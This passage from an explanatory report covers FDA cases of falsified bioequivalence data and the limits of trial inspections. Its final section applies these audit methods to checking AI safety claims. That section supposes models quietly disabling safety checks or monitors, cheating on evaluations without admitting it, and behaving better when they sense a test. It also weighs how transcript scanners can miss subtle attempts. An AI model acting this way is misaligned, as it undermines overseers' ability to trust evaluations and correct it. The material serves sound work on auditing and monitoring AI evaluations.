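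Synchron said that the man in charge of the freezers used the notebook to track pre-dose samples that the laboratory had to analyse again. The FDA checked this against the records. The laboratory had repeated the pre-dose analysis for 66 volunteers, but the page listed only 28, and the man had not taken pre-dose samples from the freezer for 13 of those 28. The firm also did not explain why he would write the numbers in pairs.

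Synchron argued that the split between groups was normal and cited four more of its own studies with the same pattern. The FDA thought these studies made matters worse, and other firms' studies of some of the same drugs did not show the pattern. High variability could not explain both the split and the matching curves, because it should scatter the ratios across the whole study and makes two people less likely to have the same curve.

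In September 2021, the FDA rejected all data from both laboratories. The decision affected more than 100 generic applications, and possibly as many as 200, according to Citeline's *More Than 100 Applications Lost Equivalence Rating Thanks To Allegedly Falsified Data*.

### Synapse

European regulators acted first against Synapse Labs, a contract laboratory in Pune. Spanish inspectors reported irregularities, and the EMA's medicines committee recommended suspending most of the medicines Synapse had tested for companies in the European Union. Citeline's *US FDA Deems Synapse’s Clinical Trials ‘Unacceptable’* describes the FDA as following the EMA's lead. The FDA wrote to Synapse about five studies in February 2024 and rejected all of the laboratory's data that June.

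In one study, the FDA found that the ratios scattered as expected for the first half of the volunteers but stayed close to 1 for the second half. In another, which measured iron in the blood, the volunteers took the drugs in four groups a few days apart. The ratios for total exposure in the first three groups were 1.18, 1.36 and 1.22, and the product failed when only those groups were counted. The fourth group's ratio was 0.83, and the study passed with that group included.

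Another Synapse study passed only because the laboratory had replaced valid results with repeat measurements. Laboratories routinely remeasure a few samples to check that their method is consistent. When some of these repeats disagreed with the originals, Synapse blamed a processing error in the original run, measured the samples a third time and reported the repeats. The FDA agreed that such a discrepancy needed investigating, but found that Synapse had not done so properly. It also noted that the supposed error had affected only samples near the peak, and only some of the volunteers whose samples the laboratory had processed together.

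Synapse argued that it had no motive to falsify data, because some of its recalculations still passed after it removed the volunteers with suspicious curves. Panexcell and Raptim made similar arguments. Recalculating without the suspect data is a sensible test when one clinic in a large trial is suspect, because the remaining data come from other clinics. Here all the data came from the same laboratory, and if its staff had falsified some results, a reviewer had little reason to trust the rest.

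MedShadow's *Hundreds Of Drugs Remain On The Market After Fraudulent Trials* quotes an October 2024 email in which an FDA official put the number of affected applications at 39, including 35 for generics. That total includes applications still under review.

### Raptim

For a product that works through the skin, a laboratory can test equivalence without volunteers by measuring how much of the drug passes through donated human skin. Raptim Research, in Navi Mumbai, did such tests for several companies. After an inspection in April 2023, FDA analysts compared its studies and found nearly identical curves for skin from different donors. The curves came from studies done about a month apart for two sponsors. The analysts found the same problem in another pair of studies.

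FDA (2025), the agency's letter to Raptim, suggests that the firm reused or re-analysed pieces of skin whose results it already knew, and recorded them under another donor. Raptim replied that well-controlled tests can give very similar curves. But in the same studies, pieces from a single donor gave quite different curves, and the FDA saw no reason why skin from different donors should match more closely.

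An outside auditor hired by Raptim found no evidence in the records that samples had been used twice. The FDA replied that it would not expect a laboratory to write down how it had falsified data. This is a fair point, but it leaves an honest laboratory with few ways to clear its name. Its best hope is to find a physical cause for the matching curves and reproduce them.

The FDA rejected all of Raptim's laboratory (in vitro) studies but decided to consider its studies in volunteers case by case. As Faegre Drinker's *FDA Identifies Data Quality and Study Conduct Concerns With Raptim Research* points out, the agency had criticised how Raptim ran the volunteer studies but had not alleged that it falsified them. Inspectors had noticed in both 2019 and 2023 that the firm rejected valid results and repeated the analyses.

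The FDA now makes similar comparisons for medical devices. In June 2026, it sent a letter to CCIC Huatongwei, a testing laboratory in Suzhou, China, listing tissue findings that were identical across several animal studies, guinea pig weights that matched those in other reports, and identical handwritten records (FDA, 2026). The laboratory attributed the tissue findings to a pathologist who had since resigned and to poor training. The FDA replied that the study director had signed those records too.

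### The cost of rejecting a laboratory's data

After the FDA rejected Synapse's data, it sent the laboratory's generic-drug clients a standard letter, *Information Request*, telling them to repeat both the clinical part and the blood analysis of their studies elsewhere. They had 30 days to send their plans. Companies with approved products could instead ask the FDA to withdraw the approval. Those that chose new studies had about a year to submit them, according to the FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2024).

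Meanwhile, the FDA changes the rating of affected generics already on sale to "BX", which means it has too little data to judge whether they are equivalent to the brand-name drug. Doctors may still prescribe these generics, but the FDA no longer recommends that pharmacists substitute them automatically. Generic companies depend heavily on that substitution, so the new rating can reduce their sales long before a new study is ready.

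The FDA left the drugs on sale with a BX rating, which means that it does not vouch for their equivalence but has not found them defective. A new study may still show that a product is equivalent. In 2021, 2024 and 2025, the FDA reported that it had found no sign of safety problems with the approved drugs involved, but as in the 1980s, that is weak evidence of safety.

Patients cannot easily find out whether their medicine is affected. The FDA treats the identity of an applicant's contractor as confidential, so it does not name the products. FDA's *Questions and Answers Regarding Data Integrity Violations at Panexcell Clinical Lab* advises people to look up their drug's rating, but many drugs are rated BX for unrelated reasons.

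Rejecting all of a laboratory's data also hurts applicants whose studies may have been sound. Panexcell offered two more studies for comparison, and the FDA agreed that it saw no anomalies in them. It rejected them along with the rest because it had no reason to believe any results from a laboratory that had created false data. That rule protects patients from fraud that the software cannot detect, but an applicant with an honest study has to repeat it, and new healthy volunteers have to take the drug and give blood to answer a question that an earlier group may already have answered.

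Many of these companies probably did not know anything was wrong. In its 2024 draft guidance, the FDA advises applicants to check a laboratory's inspection history before hiring it, but this would have helped little with Panexcell or Synchron. Inspectors discussed the suspicious data with both firms in November 2019 but did not list the data on a Form 483, and the FDA did not publish its findings until September 2021. Synchron and Synapse could both say that earlier inspections had not raised these concerns.

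Applicants could still have done some of the checking themselves. Anyone with Panexcell's dataset could have split it in two and seen the ratios reverse, and Synchron's clients could have searched their own study for matching curves. In its draft, the FDA recommends auditors who understand statistical monitoring. Raptim's clients had much less chance of noticing, because each had only its own study and the matching curves were in another company's application.

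## What do inspections miss?

An inspector can find false data only at the sites the FDA sends her to and in the records she opens. Her findings then have to reach the people deciding on the drug, and later the doctors who read about the trial in a journal. If any of these steps fails, people may keep relying on false data, and each failure needs a different remedy. For example, more inspectors would not have helped the FDA's advisers on Ketek, because the FDA did not tell them what its inspectors had already found.

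### Sites nobody visits

In fiscal year 2023 the FDA's drug centre carried out about 420 inspections of good clinical practice, the rules for running trials in people. According to Alfaro's breakdown, 82 percent (roughly 345) were of clinical investigators, the doctors who run the trial sites; 13 percent (roughly 55) were of contract research organisations; and 5 percent (roughly 20) were of sponsors. No rule requires such an inspection for every application, so the number depends largely on the agency's resources.

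Totals for the whole BIMO programme are less certain. Alfaro gives more than 1,500 inspections a year. *FDA BIMO inspection trends*, a review by the law firm HLC, gives about 650 in fiscal 2021 and just over 1,000 in 2024. *Compliance Challenges for Clinical Research Sites*, by the lawyers Weinman, Peloquin and DeLalio, counts about 5,600 from fiscal 2019 to the end of 2024, or about 900 a year. The sources probably include different kinds of inspection, but none explains the difference.

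The share of trial sites that these visits reach is even harder to determine. When the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, tried to calculate it for 2000 to 2005, the FDA had no complete list of trials. The inspector general's report, *The Food and Drug Administration's Oversight of Clinical Trials* (2007), therefore relies on an estimate. Companies had filed 15,268 applications to begin testing a product in people, and a random sample of 107 trials from a public registry averaged 23 sites each. Together, these figures suggest about 350,000 sites. The FDA had made 2,855 inspections, enough to reach just under 1 percent of them.

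The estimate is rough because it treats each application as one trial and includes trials that never supported a request to sell a product. A company may run several trials under the same application, so the true share could be lower, and the FDA had less reason to check trials that didn't support such a request. A later inspector general's report avoided the second problem by covering only trials behind 121 drugs the FDA approved. According to Psychiatric News, the report found that inspectors had visited 1.9 percent of the American sites and 0.7 percent of the foreign ones, although more than three-quarters of the patients were abroad.

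An earlier report, HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Oversight of Clinical Investigators* (2000), counted doctors instead of sites. The table also includes data on drug factories from the audit described below.

| What the FDA inspected | Fiscal year | Share inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors who had signed up to run trials | 1999 | 3.3% (468 of nearly 14,000) |
| Trial sites of all kinds | 2000–2005 | 0.8% (2,855 of about 350,000) |
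| US trial sites behind approved drugs | 2008 | 1.9% |
| Foreign trial sites behind approved drugs | 2008 | 0.7% |
| Drug factories | 2023 | 22% (1,065 inspections, 4,743 factories) |

The drug centre averaged about 224 site visits a year between 2000 and 2005, a little over half the 2023 figure. Nobody seems to have published a newer estimate of the share of sites visited, but inspectors still miss almost all the sites in large trials. At two or three visits per protocol, they would see less than 0.3 percent of the sites in a trial the size of ARISTOTLE, which had 1,034 sites.

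The FDA prefers to inspect large sites, so the share of patients covered can be higher than the share of sites. In 2000 one FDA employee told the HHS Office of Inspector General that the ideal was to cover half the patients in an application, though the agency was not achieving it. But inspectors may never visit small sites. A false result at a small site usually matters less because the site contributes little to the trial's average result, but it matters more when a trial is meant to detect rare harms, as the Ketek trial was.

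### Fewer inspectors, more surprise visits

The FDA inspects a far larger share of drug factories. It carried out 621 foreign and 444 domestic inspections of drug manufacturers in fiscal 2023, according to *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The total was 36 percent lower than in 2019, the last full year before the pandemic. Inspections fell from 305 to 212 in India and from 167 to 90 in China.

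The FDA blamed a shortage of inspectors. Between late 2021 and June 2024 it hired 105 people into its main pool of about 230 posts and lost 105. Vacancies in that pool rose from 9 to 16 percent, and seven of the nine inspector posts in the China office were empty. New recruits take time to replace experienced inspectors, and about a third of the pool lacked the experience to inspect a foreign site alone, as ProPublica reported from GAO's figures. Inspectors complained of pay, training, workload and travel, which can take up to 75 percent of their time. GAO asked the FDA for a plan to retain inspectors. In March 2026 the FDA replied that it was hiring and looking for ways to reduce their workload, and GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

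The layoffs of 2025 made matters worse, although HHS had said they would not directly affect inspectors. The inspection office lost about 170 people, many of them support staff, according to CBS News, and FDA leaders began planning for fewer routine visits. The agency later rehired some of the people who booked inspectors' travel. By April 2026 the whole FDA had 4,550 fewer staff than in fiscal 2025, a drop of almost 22 percent, according to HHS figures quoted by Pallone (2026), a Democratic congressman. That figure doesn't show how many inspectors remain.

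A reorganisation due to take effect on 1 October 2026 may also change what inspectors know. NOTUS's *The FDA Is Officially Codifying DOGE-Era Changes* reports that inspectors who specialised in medical products or clinical trials will work across several industries, reversing a change made in 2017. But two senior FDA officials wrote that the new model was "not a move to generalists" and would strengthen specialist knowledge, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*. The outcome matters particularly for data checking because the team that found Semler's spreadsheet included two specialists in electronic laboratory records, while the teams that passed Able Laboratories had looked only at paper.

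The FDA now gives foreign factories less advance notice of inspections. It used to announce most foreign inspections, often months ahead, but in 2022 it began a trial of unannounced ones in India and China, and it expanded the practice in May 2025. According to FDA figures from August 2026, 87 percent of its India office's inspections for the year so far were unannounced, up from 47 percent in fiscal 2025. In China the share rose from 19 to 61 percent.

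The percentages overstate the change in India. The India office made 139 inspections in fiscal 2025 and 76 in the part of 2026 covered, and about 65 were surprise visits in each period. The share has risen so far because the office made fewer announced visits. Surprise visits also don't help with factories that inspectors never reach.

### Records nobody opens

An inspector can visit a site and still look in the wrong place, as the seven clean inspections of Able showed. The HHS Office of Inspector General found in 2007 that inspections to verify clinical trial data usually took place two to three years after the trial had ended. By then the inspector cannot watch a doctor examine a patient, so she is unlikely to learn about a fainting spell that nobody wrote down. The FDA's deadline for deciding on the drug also limits how long she can keep looking.

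Inspectors sometimes have the evidence and miss its significance. Between 2000 and 2005, they recommended "no action" after 567 inspections for the drug centre. Centre staff who read the reports overruled 145 of these recommendations, or 26 percent, because they saw violations that the inspectors had not considered significant. The device centre overruled 15 percent. These figures cover only problems visible in the inspectors' reports, and nobody knows how many more were in charts the inspectors did not copy.

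The inspectors had little chance to learn from this. Of the 19 supervisors the inspector general's staff interviewed, 18 said that the centres rarely or never commented on the reports they received.

### Findings that go no further

The drug centre also changed 68 percent of inspectors' recommendations for official action (133 of 195), mostly to the milder "voluntary action". Usually, either the centre and the FDA's lawyers thought the violations were not serious enough for a warning letter, or the site had promised to correct them. Some of these changes were no doubt right, since the inspector had seen only one site. But the centres did not systematically record their reasons, so an outsider could not tell which changes were justified and which were too lenient.

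Other findings got lost between offices. The FDA kept six databases of these inspections, none of them complete, and the inspectors' database lacked the final classification for 48 percent of its entries. In one case from the 2000 report, the FDA's biologics centre sent a doctor a warning letter, and the drug centre later disqualified him without knowing about the letter. Timing was also a problem. A member of the device inspection staff told the HHS Office of Inspector General that reviewers heard from the staff so late in the process that the reviewers did not want bad news unless it was extreme.

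Companies have also found problems and kept them from the FDA. A sponsor had to tell the agency when it removed a doctor from a trial for breaking the rules, but not if it gave the reason as "administrative". In 1998, the FDA's drug centre reviewed recent cases of serious misconduct and found that sponsors had failed to report it, and that adequate monitoring should have detected most of the problems.

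The best-known recent case is Zolgensma, a gene therapy for young children with spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. The FDA approved it on 24 May 2019. On 28 June its maker AveXis, a subsidiary of Novartis, told the agency that someone had manipulated data from animal tests of the product. The FDA announced that August that AveXis had known about the problem before the approval. Novartis said it had first heard the allegation in mid-March, about fifteen weeks before AveXis told the FDA.

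The FDA kept Zolgensma on the market. The false data came from product testing and were a small part of the application, and the agency still trusted the results in children. Novartis said it had wanted to finish its own investigation before telling the FDA, and denied timing the disclosure around the approval. A company needs time to check an allegation, which may be false, but if the FDA had known about this one before the approval, it could have decided for itself whether to postpone its decision. Novartis later promised to tell the agency within five business days about any credible allegation affecting a pending application.

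An inspector might eventually have found the altered animal data by comparing them with the laboratory's records. But AveXis already knew of the allegation, so a duty to report it promptly would have alerted the FDA sooner and at lower cost than another inspection.

### What journals leave out

A finding can reach the FDA's reviewers and remain unknown to everyone else. In a 2015 study that also examined the ARISTOTLE trial, Charles Seife measured how often this happens. He and his students collected FDA inspection documents from 1998 to 2013 and looked for trials in which at least one site had received the agency's worst classification. The FDA had blacked out many drug and company names, so they matched the remaining details with trial registries and published articles.

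Seife's team identified 57 published trials. Inspectors had found false information in 22 of them and inadequate or inaccurate records in 35. Protocol violations were the most common problem, affecting 42 trials, and many trials had several kinds of problem. Only three of the 78 journal articles from these trials mentioned what the inspectors had found, and the team found no later corrections, retractions or expressions of concern that acknowledged it.

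In the RECORD 4 trial, surgical patients took either the blood thinner rivaroxaban or an older drug. The FDA found serious problems at eight of the 16 sites it inspected, and its reviewers considered the trial unreliable. The journal article mentioned neither the problems nor the reviewers' judgment.

Seife's sample cannot show how common misconduct is, because he deliberately selected trials with bad inspections and could identify only some of those. It also does not show that all 57 results were wrong, since one bad site among hundreds may not change a trial's conclusion. An article printed before the inspection could not have mentioned it, but its authors could later have published a correction, or repeated the analysis without the site and reported that the result held.

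The FDA is partly responsible for the silence. It knew which trials were affected, but its redactions made it hard for anyone else to identify them.

### Why the violation rate is not the fraud rate

About 1.7 percent of the BIMO inspections that Weinman and colleagues counted ended in "official action", and about 22 percent in "voluntary action". These percentages do not measure how common fraud is at trial sites.

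Many violations involve no dishonesty. Of the 42 warning letters the lawyers reviewed, 13 went to people who had started a study without asking the FDA's permission, in some cases because they thought they were testing a food supplement. A doctor who carefully invents patients, however, may pass with no violations. The inspected sites are also not a random sample.

A simple formula shows how little the 1.7 percent reveals. Let f be the share of inspected sites with fraud, s the chance that an inspection of such a site leads to official action, and v the share of the other sites that receive official action for other reasons. Then

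observed share = f × s + (1 − f) × v

If inspectors wrongly flag 1.7 percent of honest sites for fraud, the observed rate of 1.7 percent is consistent with no fraud at all. If they never flag an honest site but recognise only one fraud in ten, the same rate implies fraud at 17 percent of the inspected sites. Nobody has measured how often inspectors recognise fraud or wrongly flag honest sites, so the data are consistent with both cases.

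Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. According to GAO, official action followed 13 percent of factory inspections in 2019 and 30 percent in 2021. The increase may reflect a change in which factories the FDA inspected rather than a decline in standards. During the pandemic, the agency postponed most routine inspections and kept more of those prompted by a specific suspicion, which are more likely to find problems. It made only 365 inspections in 2021, compared with 1,671 in 2019, and the number that led to official action fell from about 217 to about 110.

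Even with a random sample of sites, the FDA could not estimate the rate of fraud without knowing how often its inspectors miss it. It could measure this, for example, by sending a second team to some of the same sites or by testing inspectors on records with known falsifications.

### Does the threat of inspection deter fraud?

Defenders of a small inspection programme can argue that it prevents more fraud than it finds. A doctor does not know whether an inspector will come, so she has a reason to keep honest records all the time. RAPS reported that an FDA official made a similar point about factories, which the agency no longer manages to visit every two years. She said companies could not predict the date, "but at some point, we will come".

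Even rare inspections could deter fraud if the penalties are severe enough. Suppose a doctor invents 50 patients and receives $400 for each, the fee in the Ketek trial, for a gain of $20,000. If her chance of an inspection is 1 percent and the inspector would recognise the fraud half the time, her chance of being caught is 1 in 200. A doctor who weighed only the expected gain and loss would stay honest if being caught were worse for her than losing $4 million. Prison and the end of her medical career might well be that bad. Weinman and colleagues describe a doctor who was sentenced to 63 months in prison in 2021 for fabricating data in a children's asthma study. Sponsors also usually ask a site about its past inspections before hiring it, which gives doctors a commercial reason to stay honest.

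The threat of inspection deters people less if they know how the FDA chooses sites. The FDA is much more likely to inspect a doctor with many trial patients than one with few, so cheating is safest on a small scale.

The FDA also seldom disqualified doctors or made return visits after finding violations. Of 348 inspections that ended in official action between 2000 and 2005, 70 percent led to a warning letter, and only 26 led to a letter starting a doctor's disqualification. The device centre found violations in 1,048 inspections but made only 36 follow-up inspections. The 2000 report identified 47 doctors who had signed up for new trials after the FDA had taken official action against them, and the agency had reinspected only about eight of them (17 percent). FDA staff reserved disqualification mainly for fraud, so these figures reflect the handling of carelessness more than of invented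 patients, but a doctor who had received a warning still had little reason to expect another visit.

Direct evidence on deterrence is scarce because a doctor who considers inventing a patient and decides against it leaves no record. Ranbaxy and Able falsified data despite regular inspections, but cases like theirs can show only where deterrence failed.

The FDA stopped most factory inspections in 2020, during the pandemic. By 2023, the share of inspections ending in official action was back near its 2019 level. That is mildly reassuring about the factories, but it is weak evidence of whether manufacturers would maintain standards without the threat of inspection. They knew that inspectors would return and could ask for records from the months they had missed.

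The trial of unannounced inspections in India and China is better designed. The FDA plans about 250 surprise visits, with at most 72 hours' notice, and about 250 with at least eight weeks' notice, and will compare what inspectors find. If the surprise visits turn up more problems, factories have probably been tidying up before the announced ones. That result would not show whether the possibility of an inspection keeps managers honest for the rest of the year. By May 2024 the FDA had started 142 of the roughly 500 visits, and it expected the final results to take several more years.

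## How could an AI safety claim be checked against its records?

Suppose a developer writes in a system card, "In 1,000 test runs the model attempted sabotage 6 times, which is below our limit of 1 percent." In each run, the model works alone on a long software task and has a chance to damage the work, for example by quietly disabling a safety check. A reader of the card can confirm that 6 in 1,000 is 0.6 percent, but needs the developer's records to check anything else.

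### The records behind one sentence

For each run, a program gives the model its instructions and tools and saves the transcript. A scorer, often another AI model with written criteria (a rubric), decides whether the transcript contains an attempt, and an employee may overrule the scorer. Someone then leaves out the runs that broke down and counts the rest.

The table applies the FDA's ALCOA criteria to each record, then two integrity tests. The factual test is whether the figure matches a record, and the contextual test is whether the surrounding records support the figure.

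| Record | ALCOA question | Factual test | Contextual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Did the program save the full exchange during the run, or did someone shorten it later? | Six transcripts contain the 6 reported attempts | The other 994 contain none |
| Scorer outputs and human overrides | Does each decision carry a time, a rubric and the name of the scorer or employee? | Six final decisions read "attempt" | Staff had good reasons for each override and also checked runs the scorer had passed |
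| Prompts and tool settings | Are these the files the program loaded, or a description written for the card? | They match the test the card describes | Nothing in them made sabotage impossible or revealed the test to the model |
| Model version | Does the log identify the exact model file, or only a product name? | It is the version named in the card | Customers get the same version |
| Run registry | Did the program make each entry when the run started? | It lists the 1,000 reported runs | It lists every other run too, with the reason for leaving it out |
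| Exclusion rules | Who wrote them, and when? | The excluded runs meet the rules | Staff applied the rules to every run, whatever the model had done |

Even a genuine transcript may be incomplete. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a model's instructions come from the test's designers, the software that connects the model to its tools, and the model's provider. An evaluator may therefore struggle to reconstruct what the model saw. Some providers also withhold the model's written reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of the reasoning analysis in its July 2026 study, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, because it did not have full access to their reasoning.

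The settings can also spoil a result without anyone noticing. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents carry out harmful requests. Its error messages showed the model a file path that could include the word "benchmark", and researchers discovered this only later. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. If that happened in the sabotage test, the reported rate would be misleading even though it matched the transcripts.

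### Which of these records do evaluators keep?

Evaluators already have good tools for keeping transcripts. UK AISI's open-source testing software, Inspect, saves them in a standard format. Some public leaderboards, including SWE-Bench and Terminal-Bench, which rank AI agents on software tasks, have begun to publish logs alongside scores. Kirgis and colleagues propose that developers do the same for their internal tests by default, with restricted access where the logs contain secrets or private data. They also propose storing the scorer's input, rubric and decision with each transcript.

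Other researchers have worked on the format of published reports. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposed a short standard summary because current reports are often hard to reproduce or leave essential questions unanswered. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a separate project, already has a monitoring tool that covers 101,843 results for 5,816 models. One problem the project is meant to address is that readers can't trace an overall claim to the evidence beneath it. A better form makes gaps easier to see, but it is still a summary when the developer fills it in.

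The European Union's Code of Practice gives developers of general-purpose AI a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories keep detailed safety records for at least ten years, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. Signatories also normally give qualified outside evaluators the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), the test sets and past evaluation results, according to the institute's comparison of developers (Future of Life Institute, 2025). "Results" could mean only the scores, though, and a reviewer of the sabotage claim already has the score.

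### The 140 runs left out

The reviewer asks for the registry and finds 1,140 runs, 140 of which the developer excluded as technical failures. Before opening a transcript, she can calculate that six attempts among the 140 would bring the total to 12 in 1,140, just over the limit. She reads all 140 transcripts and finds 9 attempts, so the total is 15 in 1,140, or 1.3 percent.

The records contain all 6 reported attempts, so the published figure has factual integrity. But it fails the contextual test, as the drug result did when the laboratory left out two failing injections of the same sample.

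Sabotage attempts also occurred in 6.4 percent of the excluded runs, against 0.6 percent of the others. If technical failures had nothing to do with sabotage, the chance of 9 or more of the 15 attempts falling among the excluded runs would be less than 1 in 50,000. But a model that deletes files or disables a monitor may crash the run, and the software will then record the run as incomplete. The difference therefore doesn't prove that someone excluded these runs on purpose.

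Removing incomplete runs is routine. Dubois and colleagues do it with one line of code in their worked example, which looks for refusals in cybersecurity tests. This probably does little harm there, but in a sabotage test the same line could remove the most important runs.

Excluding some runs is justified and can raise the rate. Suppose 80 of the 140 runs crashed before the model did anything. The model had no chance to sabotage those runs, so counting them as clean would make the rate misleadingly low. Without them the rate is 15 in 1,060, or 1.4 percent. Refusals pose a similar problem. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes one set of cybersecurity tests in which an agent refused to comply in 10 percent of its attempts. A run in which the model refuses the whole task gives little information about how it behaves when it does the work.

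The reviewer has corrected the count, but the model's true rate is still uncertain. Even if the original records had been perfect, 6 attempts in 1,000 runs would be compatible with a true rate from 0.2 to 1.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. For 15 in 1,140, the range is 0.7 to 2.2 percent. The developer should decide before the test whether its limit applies to the observed rate or to the upper end of the range. If it applies to the upper end, the model would have failed even with 6 attempts.

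### Is the registry complete?

The reviewer knew about the 140 runs only because the registry listed them. A dishonest developer could leave runs out of the registry, or repeat the whole test and register only the best attempt.

If the model's true rate is 1.5 percent, a test of 1,000 runs would give a result below 1 percent about 7 percent of the time. A developer that tried to test into compliance by repeating the test ten times would have about an even chance of getting at least one such result.

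Nobody seems to have published a standard for showing that a registry of AI test runs is complete. The checks below are proposals, adapted mainly from the FDA's methods.

The testing software should create a numbered registry entry when each run starts, before anyone knows the result, and the numbers should run in sequence. Staff could add a note that a run had failed, but could not delete the entry. The developer could also send an outside body a daily cryptographic hash of the registry, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if the file is altered even slightly. The outside body would learn nothing about the runs, but if someone later removed an entry, the registry would no longer match the earlier hashes.

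A reviewer looking for runs that were never entered in the registry needs records kept for another purpose, like the stock records that exposed Par's false batch record. For AI tests, the nearest equivalent is probably the log of computing use. Suppose the 1,140 registered runs used 228 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), an average of 200,000 each, but the test's account was charged for 270 million. The extra 42 million would be enough for 210 more runs. The developer may have used them to debug the test or run the scorer, but it should have records of that work too. The reviewer can also check the scorer's log, which should not contain more transcripts than the registry.

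The developer and the reviewer also have to agree on what counts as a run. Developers run a new test many times while fixing it, and these trial runs may be poor evidence about the model. Once the test is ready, the developer could file a plan that gives the number of runs and the exclusion rules, then count every run after that.

The plan may let the number of tests vary. UK AISI offers a tool called optstop, which continues testing where the results are uncertain and stops when the estimate is precise or stable enough. A developer can reasonably use such a rule if it chose the rule in advance, but it would be unreasonable to stop testing because the rate had just dipped below 1 percent.

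These checks can't rule out a test on machines outside the normal accounting system. The reviewer can only make runs harder to hide, by choosing records that different people keep. Anyone hiding a run would then have to alter several records or persuade colleagues to help, and one of those colleagues might come forward, as an employee did at Able Laboratories.

### The 994 clean runs

Now suppose the developer excluded nothing and the registry lists exactly 1,000 runs. The scorer may still have missed attempts among the 994 runs it passed. Four missed attempts would bring the total to 10 in 1,000, which is the limit.

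The sampling formula for clinical-trial records applies here too. Assume that the reviewer picks transcripts at random and never overlooks an attempt. If four of the 994 contain attempts and she reads 524, the chance that she misses all four is

470/994 × 469/993 × 468/992 × 467/991 ≈ 0.0496

To rule out four or more missed attempts with 95 percent confidence, she has to read 524 transcripts and find none. If she read 523, the chance of finding none when four had been missed would be slightly over 5 percent. She has to read so many because four missed attempts would be hard to find. To rule out 40 or more, she would need to read only about 70.

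If she finds one attempt among the 524 transcripts, the known total is still only 7, but she can no longer rule out four or more missed attempts. To allow for one find, she would need to sample about 750 transcripts, and she should choose between the two sample sizes before she starts.

Human readers also overlook attempts. A reader who recognises nine attempts in ten has to read about 580 of the 994 transcripts to be 95 percent confident of finding at least one of the four attempts. A reader who recognises only half would miss all four one time in 16 even after reading every transcript, so she can't reach 95 percent confidence.

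Reading transcripts to check a claim is slow. Many of the transcripts from UK AISI's safety tests run to dozens of pages, and some are as long as a novel. At 40 pages each and two minutes a page, 524 transcripts would take one person about 700 hours, or more than four months of full-time work.

It is much quicker to start with the human overrides. Suppose the scorer flagged 31 runs and employees decided that 25 were false alarms, leaving the 6 reported in the card. If four of those 25 decisions were wrong, the count would reach the limit. The reviewer could read all 25 transcripts in about a week. Ideally, she would also mix them with other transcripts and have a second reader judge them without seeing the earlier decisions.

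She should also ask whether employees checked any runs the scorer had passed. If they reviewed only the flagged runs, their corrections could only lower the reported rate.

### Can an AI model do the reading?

Evaluators already use AI models to search transcripts. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built a system of AI reviewers because it could not read every transcript by hand, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. People at CAISI confirmed every case of successful cheating that it reported. CAISI warned that spot checks may miss rare behaviour and encouraged other evaluators to report how they review transcripts.

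Dubois and colleagues, who include staff of UK AISI, CAISI and METR (a research organisation that tests AI models), call such a program a scanner and describe how to build one. The evaluator first reads some transcripts by hand and writes a rubric with examples. The scanner applies the rubric to a set of transcripts, explains each decision and cites the passages that support it. People label a sample of the same transcripts, preferably without seeing the scanner's answers. The evaluator then compares the two sets of labels, corrects the rubric and tests the scanner again. Meridian Labs' tool *Inspect Scout* includes this comparison with human labels.

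In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues first looked for refusals by searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but models often refused without using them. An AI scanner did better, though the researchers still had to change its definition of a refusal after some models gave up by claiming the task was impossible.

Scanners also make mistakes that a human reader probably wouldn't. Some start doing the task in the transcript instead of grading it. Some report content that isn't there, which is one reason to require citations. Others favour text from models similar to themselves, so a developer's model should not be the only scanner used on its own transcripts.

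The refusal scanner was right on 99 percent of 400 samples that a researcher had labelled. Similar accuracy would mean little for a sabotage scanner. If 10 of 1,000 runs contain an attempt, a scanner that never flags anything is also right 99 percent of the time. The reviewer needs to know the scanner's recall, which is the share of real attempts it catches. False alarms matter less because people can read the flagged transcripts and discard the mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues give similar advice for other rare events, such as an agent deleting a database.

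To measure recall, the reviewer needs transcripts that she knows contain attempts. UK AISI tested its cheating monitor on cases people had found by hand, but still describes its counts as lower bounds. When real cases are scarce, Dubois and colleagues suggest using synthetic ones. The reviewer could instruct a model to commit sabotage and mix the resulting transcripts with ordinary ones. If she included 59 such attempts and the scanner caught them all, she could be 95 percent confident that it catches at least 95 percent of similar attempts.

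The attempts hidden among the 994 may be different. The original scorer missed them, so they are probably subtler, and another AI model may miss them for the same reason.

Suppose the scanner reads all 994 transcripts and has the same, independent chance of catching each hidden attempt. If it catches 53 percent of them, it has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of four, the same as a perfect reader who reads 524 transcripts. If it catches 90 percent, it misses all four once in 10,000 times. If the four are subtle and it catches only 30 percent of subtle attempts, it misses all four 24 percent of the time.

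Dubois and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to sample transcripts the scanner did not flag. If a careful reviewer reads 200 of these, chosen at random, the chance that both she and the weak scanner miss all four attempts falls to about 10 percent. The reviewer could read more, or collect harder test cases for the scanner. Dubois and colleagues say it is still an open question how many human-labelled transcripts are enough.

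Asking the tested model what it did is not a good substitute for checking the records, because models that had tried to cheat in UK AISI's experiments did not consistently admit it.

### Is the tested model the one customers use?

Vitarine deliberately had the wrong product tested. An AI developer can test the wrong model without meaning to deceive anyone, because it often has to run tests before the final version exists. UK AISI, for instance, examined a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. If training continues after such a test, the transcripts come from a model that customers never use.

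There seems to be no agreed procedure for confirming that the model tested is the same as the one customers use. An inspector with access to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could compute a hash of the tested file and of the file on the servers customers use. If the hashes match, the files are the same.

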